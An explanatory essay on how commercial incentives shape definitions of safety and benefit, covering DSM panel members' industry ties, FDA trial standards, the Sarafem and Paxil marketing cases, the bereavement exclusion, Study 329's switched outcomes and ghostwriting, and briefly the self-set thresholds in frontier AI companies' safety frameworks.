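# How commercial incentives shape what counts as a safe or beneficial AI system

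## How a field decides what is safe, harmful or beneficial

Commercial influence on safety standards is the effect of sellers' financial interests on the definitions, tests and limits that a society uses to judge their products. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 works on how companies shape science and its use in policy. It found the same broad strategies in eight sectors, including tobacco, fossil fuels, gambling and pharmaceuticals. Because the works it reviewed set out to study such influence, it catalogues companies' methods but does not estimate how often companies use them.

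Psychiatry and artificial intelligence (AI) are both open to commercial influence. No blood test or scan settles whether a person has depression, so a diagnosis depends heavily on how the condition is defined. Leading AI companies write many of the definitions of danger themselves and then test their own products. People in both fields often have a conflict of interest, meaning a financial or other stake that could bias their judgment, whether or not it does. Who sets the definitions used to judge a product, and what happens to those definitions when the people who set them gain from the outcome?

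### Category, measure and threshold

Legislators make three separate decisions when they write a law against drunk driving. They choose a category, which defines the offence. This could be "driving while visibly drunk" or "driving with slowed reactions", which includes many drivers who look sober. They choose a measure, such as walking a straight line or the share of alcohol in the blood. They also choose a threshold, the level on that measure at which the police must act. Most US states set it at 0.08% blood alcohol, but Utah sets it at 0.05%.

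A brewer with a say in these decisions could argue for the narrow category, a test that regular drinkers pass, or the higher limit. Winning one might be enough. The brewer could then appear strict by conceding the others, since a low limit does little good if the test misses most drunk drivers.

### Diagnoses, drug trials and approval

American psychiatrists take their categories from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association publishes. *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM* (Oquendo et al., 2026) traces the manual's present form to its third edition, published in 1980. The association's trustees assign each edition to a task force. An entry typically lists symptoms and a rule for counting them. In the current edition, a diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including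 low mood or loss of interest, along with distress or trouble functioning. If the task force lowered the threshold from five symptoms to four, more people would qualify for the diagnosis even if nobody's symptoms had changed.

The American Psychiatric Association is redesigning the DSM. Its *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) proposes that, alongside the diagnosis, clinicians record life circumstances, biological markers and symptoms that cut across diagnoses. WBHM (2026) reported that the next version will be an online "living document" with no firm release date. It would be easier to update, so the association could change a diagnostic boundary without waiting years for a new edition.

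Diagnoses matter commercially in the United States because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs for specific uses, called indications. Under the federal regulations published online in the eCFR, a label must tie the drug to a "recognized disease or condition", so the FDA does not approve a pill for unhappiness in general. Each indication generally needs substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies, according to the FDA's draft guide for manufacturers, *Indications and Usage Section of Labeling* (2018). If a company tests a drug only in people with a moderate form of an illness, FDA reviewers may still approve it for a wider group when they have reason to think the result carries over.

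The usual study is a placebo-controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or to a placebo, an inert pill that looks the same, and try to keep both patients and doctors from knowing who takes which. They specify in advance an endpoint, the outcome that will count as success, and a comparator, the drug, dose or placebo that the product must outperform. In psychiatry the endpoint is often a score on a rating scale. A clinician asks about symptoms such as mood, sleep and guilt, scores each answer and adds up the points. The common 17-item Hamilton scale for depression runs from 0 to 52. The researchers then compare the average fall in score between the two groups.

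Companies plan and pay for most of the trials behind their drug applications, and the FDA decides whether the results are enough for approval. From the 1960s, its standard was two successful pivotal trials, the main studies behind an approval. Congress loosened the rule in 1997, and BioPharma Dive noted that many recent drugs were approved on the basis of one. In February 2026, the FDA's commissioner and his deputy announced that one trial plus supporting evidence would be the default. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) puts the chance that an ineffective drug looks effective at 250 in 10,000 for a single trial and about 6 in 10,000 (0.025 × 0.025) for two independent trials.

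Prasad and Makary argue for one trial because modern drugs already have biological evidence behind them, and because a poor comparator or a dubious endpoint can mislead across two, three or four trials. The second point is correct, since repeating a flawed design repeats the flaw, but it isn't a reason against requiring two good trials. They also expect the change to cut companies' costs substantially, and estimate that one pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million. It is unclear whether the one-trial default will last. Makary resigned in May, and his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, retreated from some policies that Makary had issued in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. Diamantas has since resigned too, and Sara Brenner is the next acting commissioner, as Bascom and Cooper (2026) reported in *HHS names new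 acting FDA commissioner*.

### Frontier models and the companies that test them

The AI cases concern frontier models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best in performance. Developers measure these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. They publish selected results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its behaviour and risks.

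Many companies have a safety framework for the gravest dangers, a published policy on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve of these policies. In a typical framework, the company names a danger, such as help with biological weapons, and describes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which new duties begin. It tests the model before release, and often during training and after release. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must protect the trained model from theft and add safeguards against misuse. Nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting a release when the safeguards fall short, and eight include conditions for halting development. All twelve include provisions for revising the policy, and Anthropic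 has already replaced the version that METR compared.

Companies' policies cover different categories of risk. Meta's covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats. Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, roughly a model acting against its makers' intentions, while Cohere's addresses risks such as malware and illegal discrimination. Thresholds also leave room for judgment. Microsoft's policy rates a model "high" risk if it gives a moderately skilled person "meaningful uplift" in developing and delivering a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, and someone has to decide how much help is meaningful. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds and to comply with it, but the developers set those thresholds themselves.

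Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access to models as ordinary users. Deeper testing was voluntary for developers, who could influence its timing, scope and publication. Some system cards did not name the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues call the developer's position a "structural conflict of interest" because the company that wants to release a model also judges whether it is too risky to release. They also report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed.

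### Where money can act

A company's earliest chance to influence a field's judgments is when experts define what counts as safe, harmful or beneficial. It can pay those experts through consulting fees, lectures or grants, or try to shape the rules of evidence they use. Legg and colleagues describe companies recruiting and funding people as trusted scientific voices, and drawing up criteria for scientific proof to use against unwelcome findings.

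A company can also influence results through its choice of test, without breaking any rule. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* includes a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most industry-funded studies compared the product with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. None of those designs can show that a rival's drug works better. The timing of measurements matters too. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which the social network X measured how much engagement with a misleading post fell after a user-written fact-checking note appeared. By then, most of the sharing had already happened.

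After the test, someone chooses what to report. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has published research suggesting that its platform helps people grieve and has other benefits, including for voting. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that each finding may be true, but object that other findings stay inside the company. A report can also mislead through its summary. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) lists ways industry funding can bias drug studies, from the framing of the question to "spin" in the conclusions.

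A company can also change the threshold for counting an effect, or use different thresholds for favorable and unfavorable results. Researchers commonly call a result significant if its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as large, is below 5%. One Meta study of well-being used a looser 10% threshold for benefits. A later collaboration between Meta and academics, on the 2020 US election, found that leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 1.5%, but a correction for the number of outcomes tested raised it to 7.6%, and the researchers called the effect not significant. The correction is good practice in a study with many outcomes, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues object to the double standard, because 7.6% would have met the threshold in the well-being study.

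Marketing brings favourable results to the people who act on them. Legg and colleagues list several channels, including practice guidelines, textbooks, educational events and reprints of journal articles. A doctor may learn about a trial only through these channels, long after anyone could have questioned its design.

### Fraud, bias and selection

Most of these routes can produce a slanted result without anyone inventing data or knowingly deceiving, although fraud is the simplest explanation. An honest person with something to gain can unconsciously bias a result by settling many small doubts in the same direction, such as which patients to exclude or when to stop looking for a fault. Brundage and colleagues describe a related pressure inside AI companies, where safety teams may face demands to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date.

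Industry funding can skew a field's findings even if every researcher is free of bias. Scientists differ in their methods, and some methods tend to make a product look good. A company that funds only the scientists who already use those methods doesn't need to influence their work. The funded scientists publish more, win promotion, and go on to edit journals and review other people's work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". In their example, pharmaceutical companies supported researchers whose methods tended to make drugs for irregular heartbeat look safe and effective, and a misconduct investigation would have cleared all of those researchers.

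Some gaps in safety testing have little to do with money. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that companies' internal red teams, the staff who attack a model to find its faults, are mostly adult technical professionals and so look for failures that such people can imagine. If that is right, a team of similar people with no commercial stake would miss the same failures.

### Telling influence from honest disagreement

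Experts disagree about definitions for good reasons, and a decision that profits a company may still be correct. Four kinds of evidence help distinguish such disagreements and decisions from those distorted by commercial incentives: internal documents, results that vary by sponsor, changes timed to product launches, and independent reanalysis. Each of the cases that follow is judged on this evidence.

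Internal documents come closest to showing intent. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company hid research on risks to children. They also alleged that its lawyers had advised researchers against collecting sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions protected the privacy of minors. Such documents usually become public through leaks or lawsuits, which are more likely to expose the worst cases, so they are a poor guide to what is normal in an industry.

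The evidence for sponsorship bias, the tendency of studies to favour whoever paid for them, is statistical. Analysts sort published trials by who paid and compare the outcomes, a method that Sismondo (2021) describes in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The largest synthesis, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh and colleagues, included 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 in 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. Differences in trial quality, as measured by the usual checklists, did not explain the bias, and sponsored trials did better on blinding.

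Part of the gap could have an innocent explanation, since a company that drops weak drugs early will have more real successes to test. Lundh and colleagues also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often, which this cannot easily explain, though the finding is based on only six papers. The amount of industry involvement may matter too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded only by industry and 80.1% of those with mixed funding.

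Timing is weaker evidence. It is suspicious when a company loosens a definition just before launching a product that would have failed the old one, but a new product can also expose real faults in an old rule. It helps to know whether the company gave its reasons beforehand, and whether it has ever tightened a rule against its own commercial interest. The same question arises when a company changes conditions during a study. While academics were studying Facebook around the 2020 election, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the published research did not at first disclose. The election was a legitimate reason for the measures, but they meant that the platform had less harmful content during the study than it ordinarily did.

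Reanalysis can test whether someone without the company's stake reaches the same answer from the same data. Psychiatry's best-known example is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant Paxil in teenagers. Reanalysis requires access to the data, but only five of 409 highly cited trials with industry funding had data available to others. Its value also depends on who does it. Legg and colleagues found that companies obtained the raw data behind unfavourable studies and reanalysed it to refute them. Reanalysts therefore need to publish their methods and disclose any stake, as the original researchers should.

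## Who writes the list of mental disorders

For each edition of the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's task force relies on smaller panels, called work groups, to draft the changes to each family of diagnoses. Drug companies have no seat on the task force or the work groups, but many members have consulted or lectured for those companies or run their trials. New wording in a diagnosis can enlarge the market for a drug.

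### Payments to the manual's authors

The Association published no financial disclosures for the panel members who wrote the fourth edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-IV (1994). Lisa Cosgrove and Sheldon Krimsky investigated those members' ties themselves in 2006, then examined the ties of DSM-5 panel members, who had to declare their interests. *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry* (Cosgrove and Krimsky, 2012) found that 57% of the DSM-IV task force and 69% of the DSM-5 task force had ties to drug companies. Ties were most common in work groups on conditions that doctors usually treat first with drugs. In these groups, 67% of the 12 members for mood disorders, 83% of the 12 for psychotic disorders and all seven for sleep disorders had ties.

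The rise from 57% to 69% is uncertain because only the DSM-5 authors had to declare their ties, so the researchers could more easily have missed some among the DSM-IV authors. The DSM-5 task force also had only 29 members, so three or four people would account for the difference. A safer conclusion is that mandatory disclosure did not reduce the ties.

The disclosure forms also let DSM-5 members write "honoraria" instead of naming a speakers' bureau, so no member reported belonging to one. A company that runs a speakers' bureau hires doctors to give talks about its product, and typically has the right to control what they present. Cosgrove and Krimsky searched the internet and found that 15% of the 141 work group members had acknowledged elsewhere that they sat on a company's speakers' bureau or advisory board.

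For the 2022 text revision, DSM-5-TR, researchers no longer had to rely on what authors declared, because the US government's Open Payments database records what drug and device companies pay physicians. In *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR*, Davis, Diianni and colleagues searched the database for the 92 US-based physicians among the manual's 168 contributors. They found that 55 of the 92 (60%) received industry payments between 2016 and 2019, totaling $14.2 million. Only two of the six task force members in the sample received any. Critics sometimes confuse these figures. For example, Jackman, Sharma and colleagues (2026) attributed the 60% figure to the task force in *Revising the DSM-VI*.

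A few people received most of the money. According to The Transmitter's *Physicians who oversaw diagnostic manual's revision had pharma funding*, $8.4 million went to the 12-person group on movement disorders caused by medication, including $2.7 million to one member. Research accounted for 70.6% of the total. The Hospitalist reported that one physician received just under $14. Aaron Mitchell, an oncologist who studies health services, told The Transmitter he suspected that many of the physicians had received no more than a free meal.

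The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many authors had enough at stake to affect their judgment. Nineteen contributors shared a smaller but more worrying sum, $1.8 million, for services other than consulting, which include speaking for companies. Bernard Lo, a medical ethicist, told The Hospitalist that members of speakers' bureaus are "basically salespeople" and should not sit on any guideline panel.

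Such ties are common across medicine. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* cites a review of 37 studies that found 45% of 14,764 medical guideline authors had at least one conflict of interest. The share ranged from 6% to 100% between studies. The DSM's authors are above the average but well within that range.

### Do panels with ties widen definitions?

*Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the most recent US panel decisions on the definitions of common conditions, from high blood pressure to depression. Of the 16 publications it found, covering 14 conditions, ten proposed changes that would widen the definition, one proposed a narrower definition, and five had an unclear effect. Some panels created a "pre-disease", such as pre-hypertension. Others lowered a threshold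 or adopted a test that would find more cases.

Fourteen of the panels had published disclosures. On average, 75% of their members had industry ties, typically to seven companies each. The companies with the most ties to a panel nearly always had a drug on the market or in development for the condition that panel covered.

These figures do not show that the ties caused the widening. Nearly every panel had members with ties, so Moynihan and colleagues had no comparison group and drew no causal conclusion. The individual cases are also mixed. On the one panel that narrowed its definition, for anaemia in kidney disease, 15 of the 17 members had ties. The DSM-5 group on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder widened its definition under a chair with no ties.

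Experts also have non-financial reasons to widen a definition. Allen Frances, who chaired the DSM-IV task force and became a prominent critic of DSM-5, told The Hospitalist that money is the smaller problem. He thinks people who have spent their careers on a diagnosis will always favour expanding it. He proposes a neutral board that includes many primary care doctors, who write 80% of psychiatric prescriptions, with specialists advising but not deciding. If Frances is right, experts with no industry income would still tend to widen the diagnoses they study.

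Moynihan and colleagues also found that none of the 16 publications rigorously assessed the possible harms of a wider definition, such as needless treatment or stigma. This omission is serious whatever its cause, because a panel that considers only the patients it might help will nearly always find a reason to widen the definition.

### Premenstrual dysphoric disorder and Sarafem

Premenstrual dysphoric disorder (PMDD) involves severe irritability, low mood or anxiety in the days before a period. The symptoms lift soon after the period starts. The Association put an early version of the diagnosis in an appendix to the DSM in 1987 and kept the condition in an appendix in 1994, as a proposal that needed further study. Opponents feared that the diagnosis would turn an ordinary part of women's lives into a mental illness.

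Eli Lilly's US patent protection for the antidepressant Prozac was then nearing its end, and it ran out in 2001. In 1998 Lilly helped pay for a meeting at which researchers concluded that PMDD was a distinct condition. The FDA approved Prozac's active ingredient, fluoxetine, for PMDD in 2000, and Lilly sold it for that use under a new name, Sarafem, in pink and lavender capsules. Within months the FDA objected to a television advertisement that showed a woman struggling with a shopping trolley, because it did not clearly distinguish PMDD from ordinary premenstrual symptoms.

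In 2003, however, the scientific committee of the European medicines agency found that PMDD was not a well-established disease across Europe. It feared that women with milder symptoms would receive the diagnosis and take fluoxetine unnecessarily. Lilly had to remove PMDD from the drug's approved uses in Europe.

The Association made PMDD a full diagnosis in the main text of the DSM in 2013. Lilly's campaign has not been shown to have caused that decision. The company got its approval 13 years earlier, while the condition was still in the appendix, so it had not needed the Association's full endorsement. By 2013, cheap generic fluoxetine had been on sale for more than a decade and Lilly had sold the Sarafem brand. Other companies still marketed products for PMDD, including Bayer with its contraceptive Yaz. Lilly may have influenced the decision indirectly, since company-funded trials and publicity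 helped make the condition familiar to doctors.

Good clinical reasons also supported the change. Placebo-controlled trials had found that fluoxetine and similar drugs relieve the symptoms. The DSM-5 criteria call for daily symptom ratings over at least two cycles, which should exclude many women with milder complaints. A woman whose doctors had dismissed her symptoms for years gained a name for her condition and a better chance of treatment. The World Health Organization later added PMDD to its own classification of diseases. The European committee's fear was still reasonable, because a busy doctor can skip the daily ratings and prescribe anyway.

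### Social anxiety disorder and Paxil

When the Association introduced social phobia in the DSM's third edition in 1980, it described the condition as apparently rare. The 1987 revision widened the category to include people who fear most social situations. Under the earlier rules, many of them would have received a diagnosis of avoidant personality disorder instead. In 1994 the Association added a second name, social anxiety disorder.

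Estimates of how common social phobia was rose steeply. A large US survey in the early 1980s, using the 1980 criteria, found that between 2% and 3% of people had social phobia at some point in their lives. A national survey in the early 1990s, using the 1987 criteria, found that about 13% did. The later interviewers also asked about more situations, including public speaking.

The threshold for counting a case mattered at least as much. Murray Stein and colleagues showed this in 1994 with a telephone survey of 526 people in Winnipeg, Canada. The share of people with social phobia ranged from 1.9% to 18.7%, depending on how much distress or disruption the researchers required.

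In 1999, SmithKline Beecham's Paxil became the first drug to win FDA approval for social anxiety disorder. The company's public relations firm ran a campaign that asked people to imagine being allergic to other people. Brendan Koerner reported in *Mother Jones* in 2002 that the posters did not name Paxil and instead carried the names of a coalition of non-profit groups, including the American Psychiatric Association. Paxil's product director told *Advertising Age* that every marketer dreams of finding an unknown market and developing it, and that the company had done so with social anxiety disorder.

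The campaign cannot have caused the wider definition or the higher estimates, because both came years before it. Here the influence ran mainly from the committee to the company. Psychiatrists defined the disorder broadly, researchers estimated how many people had it, and SmithKline Beecham then had a large group of potential customers to advertise to. The campaign could still have affected how many people saw themselves in the diagnosis and asked for a drug.

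Some of them benefited from that. Severe social anxiety can keep people out of school, work and relationships, and many sufferers had assumed they were just shy and nothing could be done. But talking therapy also works for the condition, and a company selling pills had little reason to advertise therapy.

### Grief and the diagnosis of depression

Suppose a woman's husband died three weeks ago. She has been low nearly every day since, sleeps badly, has little appetite, feels exhausted and cannot concentrate. She is in great distress but still manages at work. She has had five of the nine symptoms of major depression for more than two weeks.

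Under DSM-IV, her doctor would normally not have diagnosed depression, because the manual's bereavement exclusion ruled out the diagnosis for symptoms explained by a recent death. The exclusion did not apply if the symptoms lasted longer than two months or included warning signs such as suicidal thoughts, a morbid sense of worthlessness or severe trouble functioning. DSM-5 removed the exclusion in 2013 and added a note that clinicians should use judgment in telling grief from depression. The woman's doctor may now diagnose her with depression, though the manual does not require it.

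Eight of the 12 members of the mood disorders work group that made the change had industry ties. Moynihan and colleagues found that Pfizer and Lilly, which both sold antidepressants, each had ties to five members. In December 2012 *The Washington Post* reported that Sidney Zisook, a psychiatrist who advised the group, had earlier led a manufacturer-funded study of the antidepressant Wellbutrin in bereaved people. The study was small and had no placebo group.

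Companies stood to gain from the change without running new trials. Their drugs were already approved for major depression, so bereaved people who newly met the definition became potential customers. The gain was smaller than it would have been a decade earlier, because most of the leading antidepressants already had generic competitors. No company ran a marketing campaign comparable to those for Sarafem and Paxil, and no public evidence shows that a company asked for the change or that members' ties decided it.

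The group had a scientific argument for removing the exception for bereavement. Kenneth Kendler, Zisook and a colleague reported in 2008 that depression after a death closely resembled depression after other stressful events. DSM-IV made no exception for people who became depressed after a divorce or the loss of a job, so the one for bereavement looked arbitrary. Supporters of the change also feared that doctors would dismiss a dangerous depression as grief and leave it untreated.

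Jerome Wakefield and Michael First, two critics of the change, argued from the same resemblance that the manual should extend the exclusion to other losses. If brief sadness after a death is normal, they reasoned, brief sadness after a divorce may be too. Later studies gave them some support. People whose only depression had been a brief, uncomplicated reaction to a death were no more likely to become depressed later than people with no history of depression. The old rule already had exceptions for suicidal thoughts and other danger signs, which weakens the argument that removing it was necessary for safety.

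Research could show that the two kinds of depression were alike, but it could not settle whether to treat both as illness or neither. That choice depended on whether failing to diagnose a depressed widow is worse than diagnosing one who is only grieving. An expert with no industry income could have chosen either way. The work group responded to the concern about treating normal sadness as illness by saying that doctors should diagnose only when distress or impairment requires clinical care. That leaves the decision to each doctor's judgment, and doctors often have little time to make it.

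The dispute resumed in 2022, when the Association added prolonged grief disorder, which in adults means intense grief that lasts at least a year. *Industry influence on mental health research* (Cosgrove, Patterson and Bursztajn, 2024) points to a trial of naltrexone, an addiction drug, as a treatment for the disorder, and warns that approval would let one manufacturer, Mallinckrodt, raise the price significantly. However, naltrexone is off-patent, so competition from generics could limit any increase. A trial that follows a new diagnosis also does not show that a company helped create the diagnosis.

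### The Association's rules and their gaps

For DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association asked for disclosure and also capped financial ties to industry. In *APA Takes Stringent Approach to Selecting DSM Appointees* (2008), the Association's president, Carolyn Robinowitz, set the caps out as $10,000 a year in industry income and $50,000 in company shares for everyone working on the manual. Some members had wanted to bar anyone with industry support, while others thought full disclosure was enough. Robinowitz noted that industry paid for almost two-thirds of US medical research, so a complete ban would have excluded many active researchers.

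The limits did not count unrestricted research grants, which leave the researcher in full control of the work. Cosgrove and Krimsky objected that a large grant can create a sense of obligation even if the company attaches no conditions. They proposed banning anyone with ties from the task force. In work groups, they would let experts with ties advise but not vote, and only when no independent expert was available.

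The Association told The Hospitalist that the chairs and steering committee for DSM-5-TR could have no more than $5,000 in industry income, and that many had none. It said that every contributor disclosed their interests to a conflict-of-interest committee, and that reviewers rechecked text by anyone the committee flagged and deleted any content that showed possible bias. It added that the revision mainly updated the manual with new research. But the Association, which had published the disclosures for DSM-5, did not publish them for DSM-5-TR, so outsiders could not check how well this system worked.

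Two people who worked on the manuals rejected the suggestion of influence. Alan Schatzberg, who edited the DSM-5-TR chapter on movement disorders, told The Transmitter that finding enough experts without industry ties would be hard, if not impossible. William Narrow, the research director for DSM-5, said he had seen no decision made to benefit industry. Cosgrove does not allege conscious wrongdoing, but she argues that bias can be unconscious and that nobody can assess its effect without transcripts of the meetings or published reasons for each change. Narrow's account is relevant evidence, but a participant is poorly placed to notice a bias that most of the group may share.

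The Association has some evidence that strict limits make recruitment harder. More than a quarter of nominees to the committees that review proposed changes had withdrawn because of the restrictions, according to Psychiatric News' *Board Approves ‘A Roadmap for the Future of Psychiatry’*. Cosgrove replies that every field of medicine has hundreds of experts without industry ties. The withdrawals do not refute her, because they do not show whether equally good replacements existed.

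The board loosened the rules for those committees in 2023. The American Psychiatric Association's *Disclosure of Affiliations and Interests Policy* (2023) still limits task force members to $5,000 a year from industry for services such as consulting and speaking. Review committee members may exceed that limit if their interest is indirect, out of date or unrelated to their role, and if qualified people without conflicts are not readily available. Most members of these top-level groups must have no industry interest.

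The cap still excludes industry-sponsored research support, which made up most of the $14.2 million paid to the DSM-5-TR physicians. Work group members, who had a $10,000 limit for DSM-5, now have to disclose their interests but have no cap. The board also agreed to make DSM participants' disclosures available in print and online, which would correct the main fault of the DSM-5-TR process. But the policy keeps dollar amounts confidential, so readers may not be able to tell a free meal from a large consulting contract.

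These rules will matter more if the American Psychiatric Association updates the next edition continually. Nitin Gogtay, a vice chair of the committee planning that edition, said on the Association's podcast *Mental Health Pathfinders* that an independent committee already assesses proposed changes to the current manual as they arrive. If revisions became more frequent, such committees would have more decisions to make, and outsiders would have less time to examine each one.

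The plan also makes room for biological tests, which could give the companies that make them a stake in the manual's wording. Jonathan Alpert, the other vice chair, told reporters that the committee wants a rigorous framework for deciding which tests are ready for use, according to Psychiatric Times' *A New and Improved DSM?* (2026). The 2023 policy covers income from device and biotechnology companies as well as drug makers. But it predates the planning committee, which the American Psychiatric Association set up in 2024, and the Association did not mention conflict-of-interest rules when it announced the plan in January 2026.

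## A trial of Paxil in teenagers: Study 329

SmithKline Beecham already sold Paxil to adults when researchers began testing it on depressed teenagers in 1994. Doctors could legally prescribe it to teenagers, but the company could not promote that use without FDA approval. The company ran three trials in young people with depression, and Study 329 is the best known. The dispute is over which outcomes count as success and which events count as suicidal, not over whether the patients had major depression.

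### The plan and the result

Martin Keller, a psychiatrist at Brown University, and academic colleagues proposed the trial to the company in 1992. Psychiatrists at 12 centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 people aged 12 to 18. They had all been depressed for at least eight weeks, and the average was more than a year. The trial excluded anyone who had a definite suicide plan or had attempted suicide during the current episode.

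A computer-generated list assigned 93 of them to Paxil, 95 to the older antidepressant imipramine, and 87 to a placebo. All three came in identical capsules. Treatment lasted eight weeks, and everyone also had a weekly session of supportive therapy. Patients who improved could continue treatment for another six months.

The two primary endpoints in the protocol, the trial's written plan, were the fall in a patient's total score on the Hamilton depression scale and "response", meaning that the score had at least halved or dropped to 8 or below. The protocol also listed six secondary outcomes and set 4 points on the Hamilton scale as a difference large enough to matter to patients.

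Paxil did not come close to that. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) later reanalysed the data in *Restoring Study 329* and found that scores fell by 10.7 points on Paxil, 9.1 on the placebo and 9.0 on imipramine. About 67% of patients responded to Paxil and 55% to the placebo, a gap that chance could easily explain. None of the eight outcomes in the protocol showed a statistically significant advantage for Paxil, but seven favoured it, so the trial could not rule out a small benefit.

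The high dose of imipramine, the comparison drug, also helped Paxil look good. Doctors raised every imipramine patient to 200 mg a day within four weeks, whether or not a lower dose was working. The average dose was 206 mg, compared with 140 mg in the company's earlier trials in adults. Almost a third of the imipramine patients stopped treatment because of side effects, many of them heart problems, which the company later emphasised to its sales force.

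### Four outcomes that were not in the protocol

Keller and 21 co-authors published the results in July 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*. They concluded that Paxil was "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents". They based the claim of effectiveness on four outcomes that were not in the protocol. In *Clinical trials and drug promotion* (2008), Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield used company documents from a lawsuit to trace where those outcomes came from. The table compares the protocol with the published paper. A p-value of 0.05 or less counts as significant.

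| Outcome, Paxil against placebo | p-value | In the protocol | In the 2001 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in total Hamilton score | 0.13 | Yes, primary | Yes |
| Response | 0.11 | Yes, primary | Yes |
| Depression score from a diagnostic interview | 0.07 | Yes | Yes |
| Average rating of overall improvement | 0.09 | Yes | Yes |
| Independence in daily life | 0.15 | Yes | No |
| Self-perception | 0.54 | Yes | No |
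| Impact of sickness | 0.46 | Yes | No |
| Relapse | 0.24 | Yes | No |
| Hamilton score of 8 or below ("remission") | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| Depressed mood item on the Hamilton scale | 0.001 | No | Yes |
| Depressed mood item in the interview | 0.05 | No | Yes |
| Rated "much" or "very much" improved | 0.02 | No | Yes |

It matters when the researchers chose these outcomes. In October 1997, they learned which patients had taken which drug. Remission appears in company documents from before that date, but the interview's mood item does not appear in any until at least eight months after it. James McCafferty, a senior scientist at the company, later explained that the analysis had shown "a strong statistical trend and we were looking for corroborative evidence".

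The paper also blurred the difference between remission and response. A patient whose score fell from 30 to 14 had responded but was not in remission. The results section falsely stated that Paxil had beaten the placebo on response, which it identified as the primary outcome. The figures that followed were for remission. A careful reader could find the true result for response in the main table, but many doctors read only the summary.

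### How often chance produces a success

If Paxil were an inert pill, an outcome tested at the 5% level would have a 95% chance of correctly showing no difference. With eight independent outcomes, the chance that all of them show no difference is 0.95⁸, or 66%, which leaves a 34% chance of at least one false success. Jureidini and colleagues found that the company had tested at least 27 outcomes. With 27 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false success rises to 75%.

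These figures overstate the chance of a fluke in Paxil's favour, because the tests looked for a difference in either direction and half of the flukes would favour the placebo. The chance of at least one such fluke for Paxil is 18% with eight outcomes and 50% with 27.

Paxil had four successes, but the 27 outcomes were far from independent. A teenager whose mood lifts will score better on both mood items, on the total Hamilton score and on the doctor's overall rating. If the Paxil group happened to include a few more teenagers who would have recovered anyway, all of these measures would improve together. Four successes would have been fairly good evidence that Paxil worked if the outcomes had been independent, because an inert drug would then do that well less than 1% of the time.

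Correlation between the outcomes therefore lowers the chance of getting at least one false success, down to 5% if the outcomes are perfectly correlated. It also makes false successes tend to occur together, so the four favourable results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

A simple way to correct for multiple outcomes is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 27 tests, the threshold becomes about 0.2%, and only the Hamilton mood item would pass. This correction is too strict for correlated outcomes, but it depends on the list of 27 being complete, and nobody can be sure of that when researchers choose outcomes after seeing the data.

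The mood result justified another trial, and the company had already run two. Paxil did not beat the placebo on the primary outcomes of either one. *Antidepressants in Children and Adolescents* summarises a later synthesis covering 5,260 young people. The synthesis estimated Paxil's advantage over placebo at 0.16 standard deviations, a small effect, with a margin of error that ranged from a large benefit to a moderate harm.

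### The memo and the medical writer

By October 1998 the company knew that Study 329 and a second trial had failed. In an internal position paper, its medical affairs staff set out to "minimize any potential negative commercial impact" by managing the release of the results. They planned to publish the positive data from Study 329. *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (Murgatroyd, 2025) quotes another passage, in which the staff wrote that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that efficacy had not been demonstrated, because that would damage the drug's profile.

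The company had already hired a medical communications firm, Scientific Therapeutics Information, which offered to produce the article for $17,250. Sally Laden, who worked for the firm, testified that she wrote the first draft from a summary of the company's report before she had spoken to Keller. Keller testified that the draft came from his ideas and that Laden had typed up words they had discussed. The first draft's title page supports Laden's account, since it lists her as having prepared the manuscript for McCafferty. The published paper thanked her for "editorial assistance".

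McHenry and Jureidini (2008), in *Industry-Sponsored Ghostwriting in Clinical Trial Reporting*, compared the drafts and found that the conclusion hardly changed between the first and the last. At least ten of the 22 authors made no recognisable contribution to the text. Keller told Laden she had done "a superb job" and sent her minor changes. The investigators' contract also required them to get the company's approval before publishing anything from the trial.

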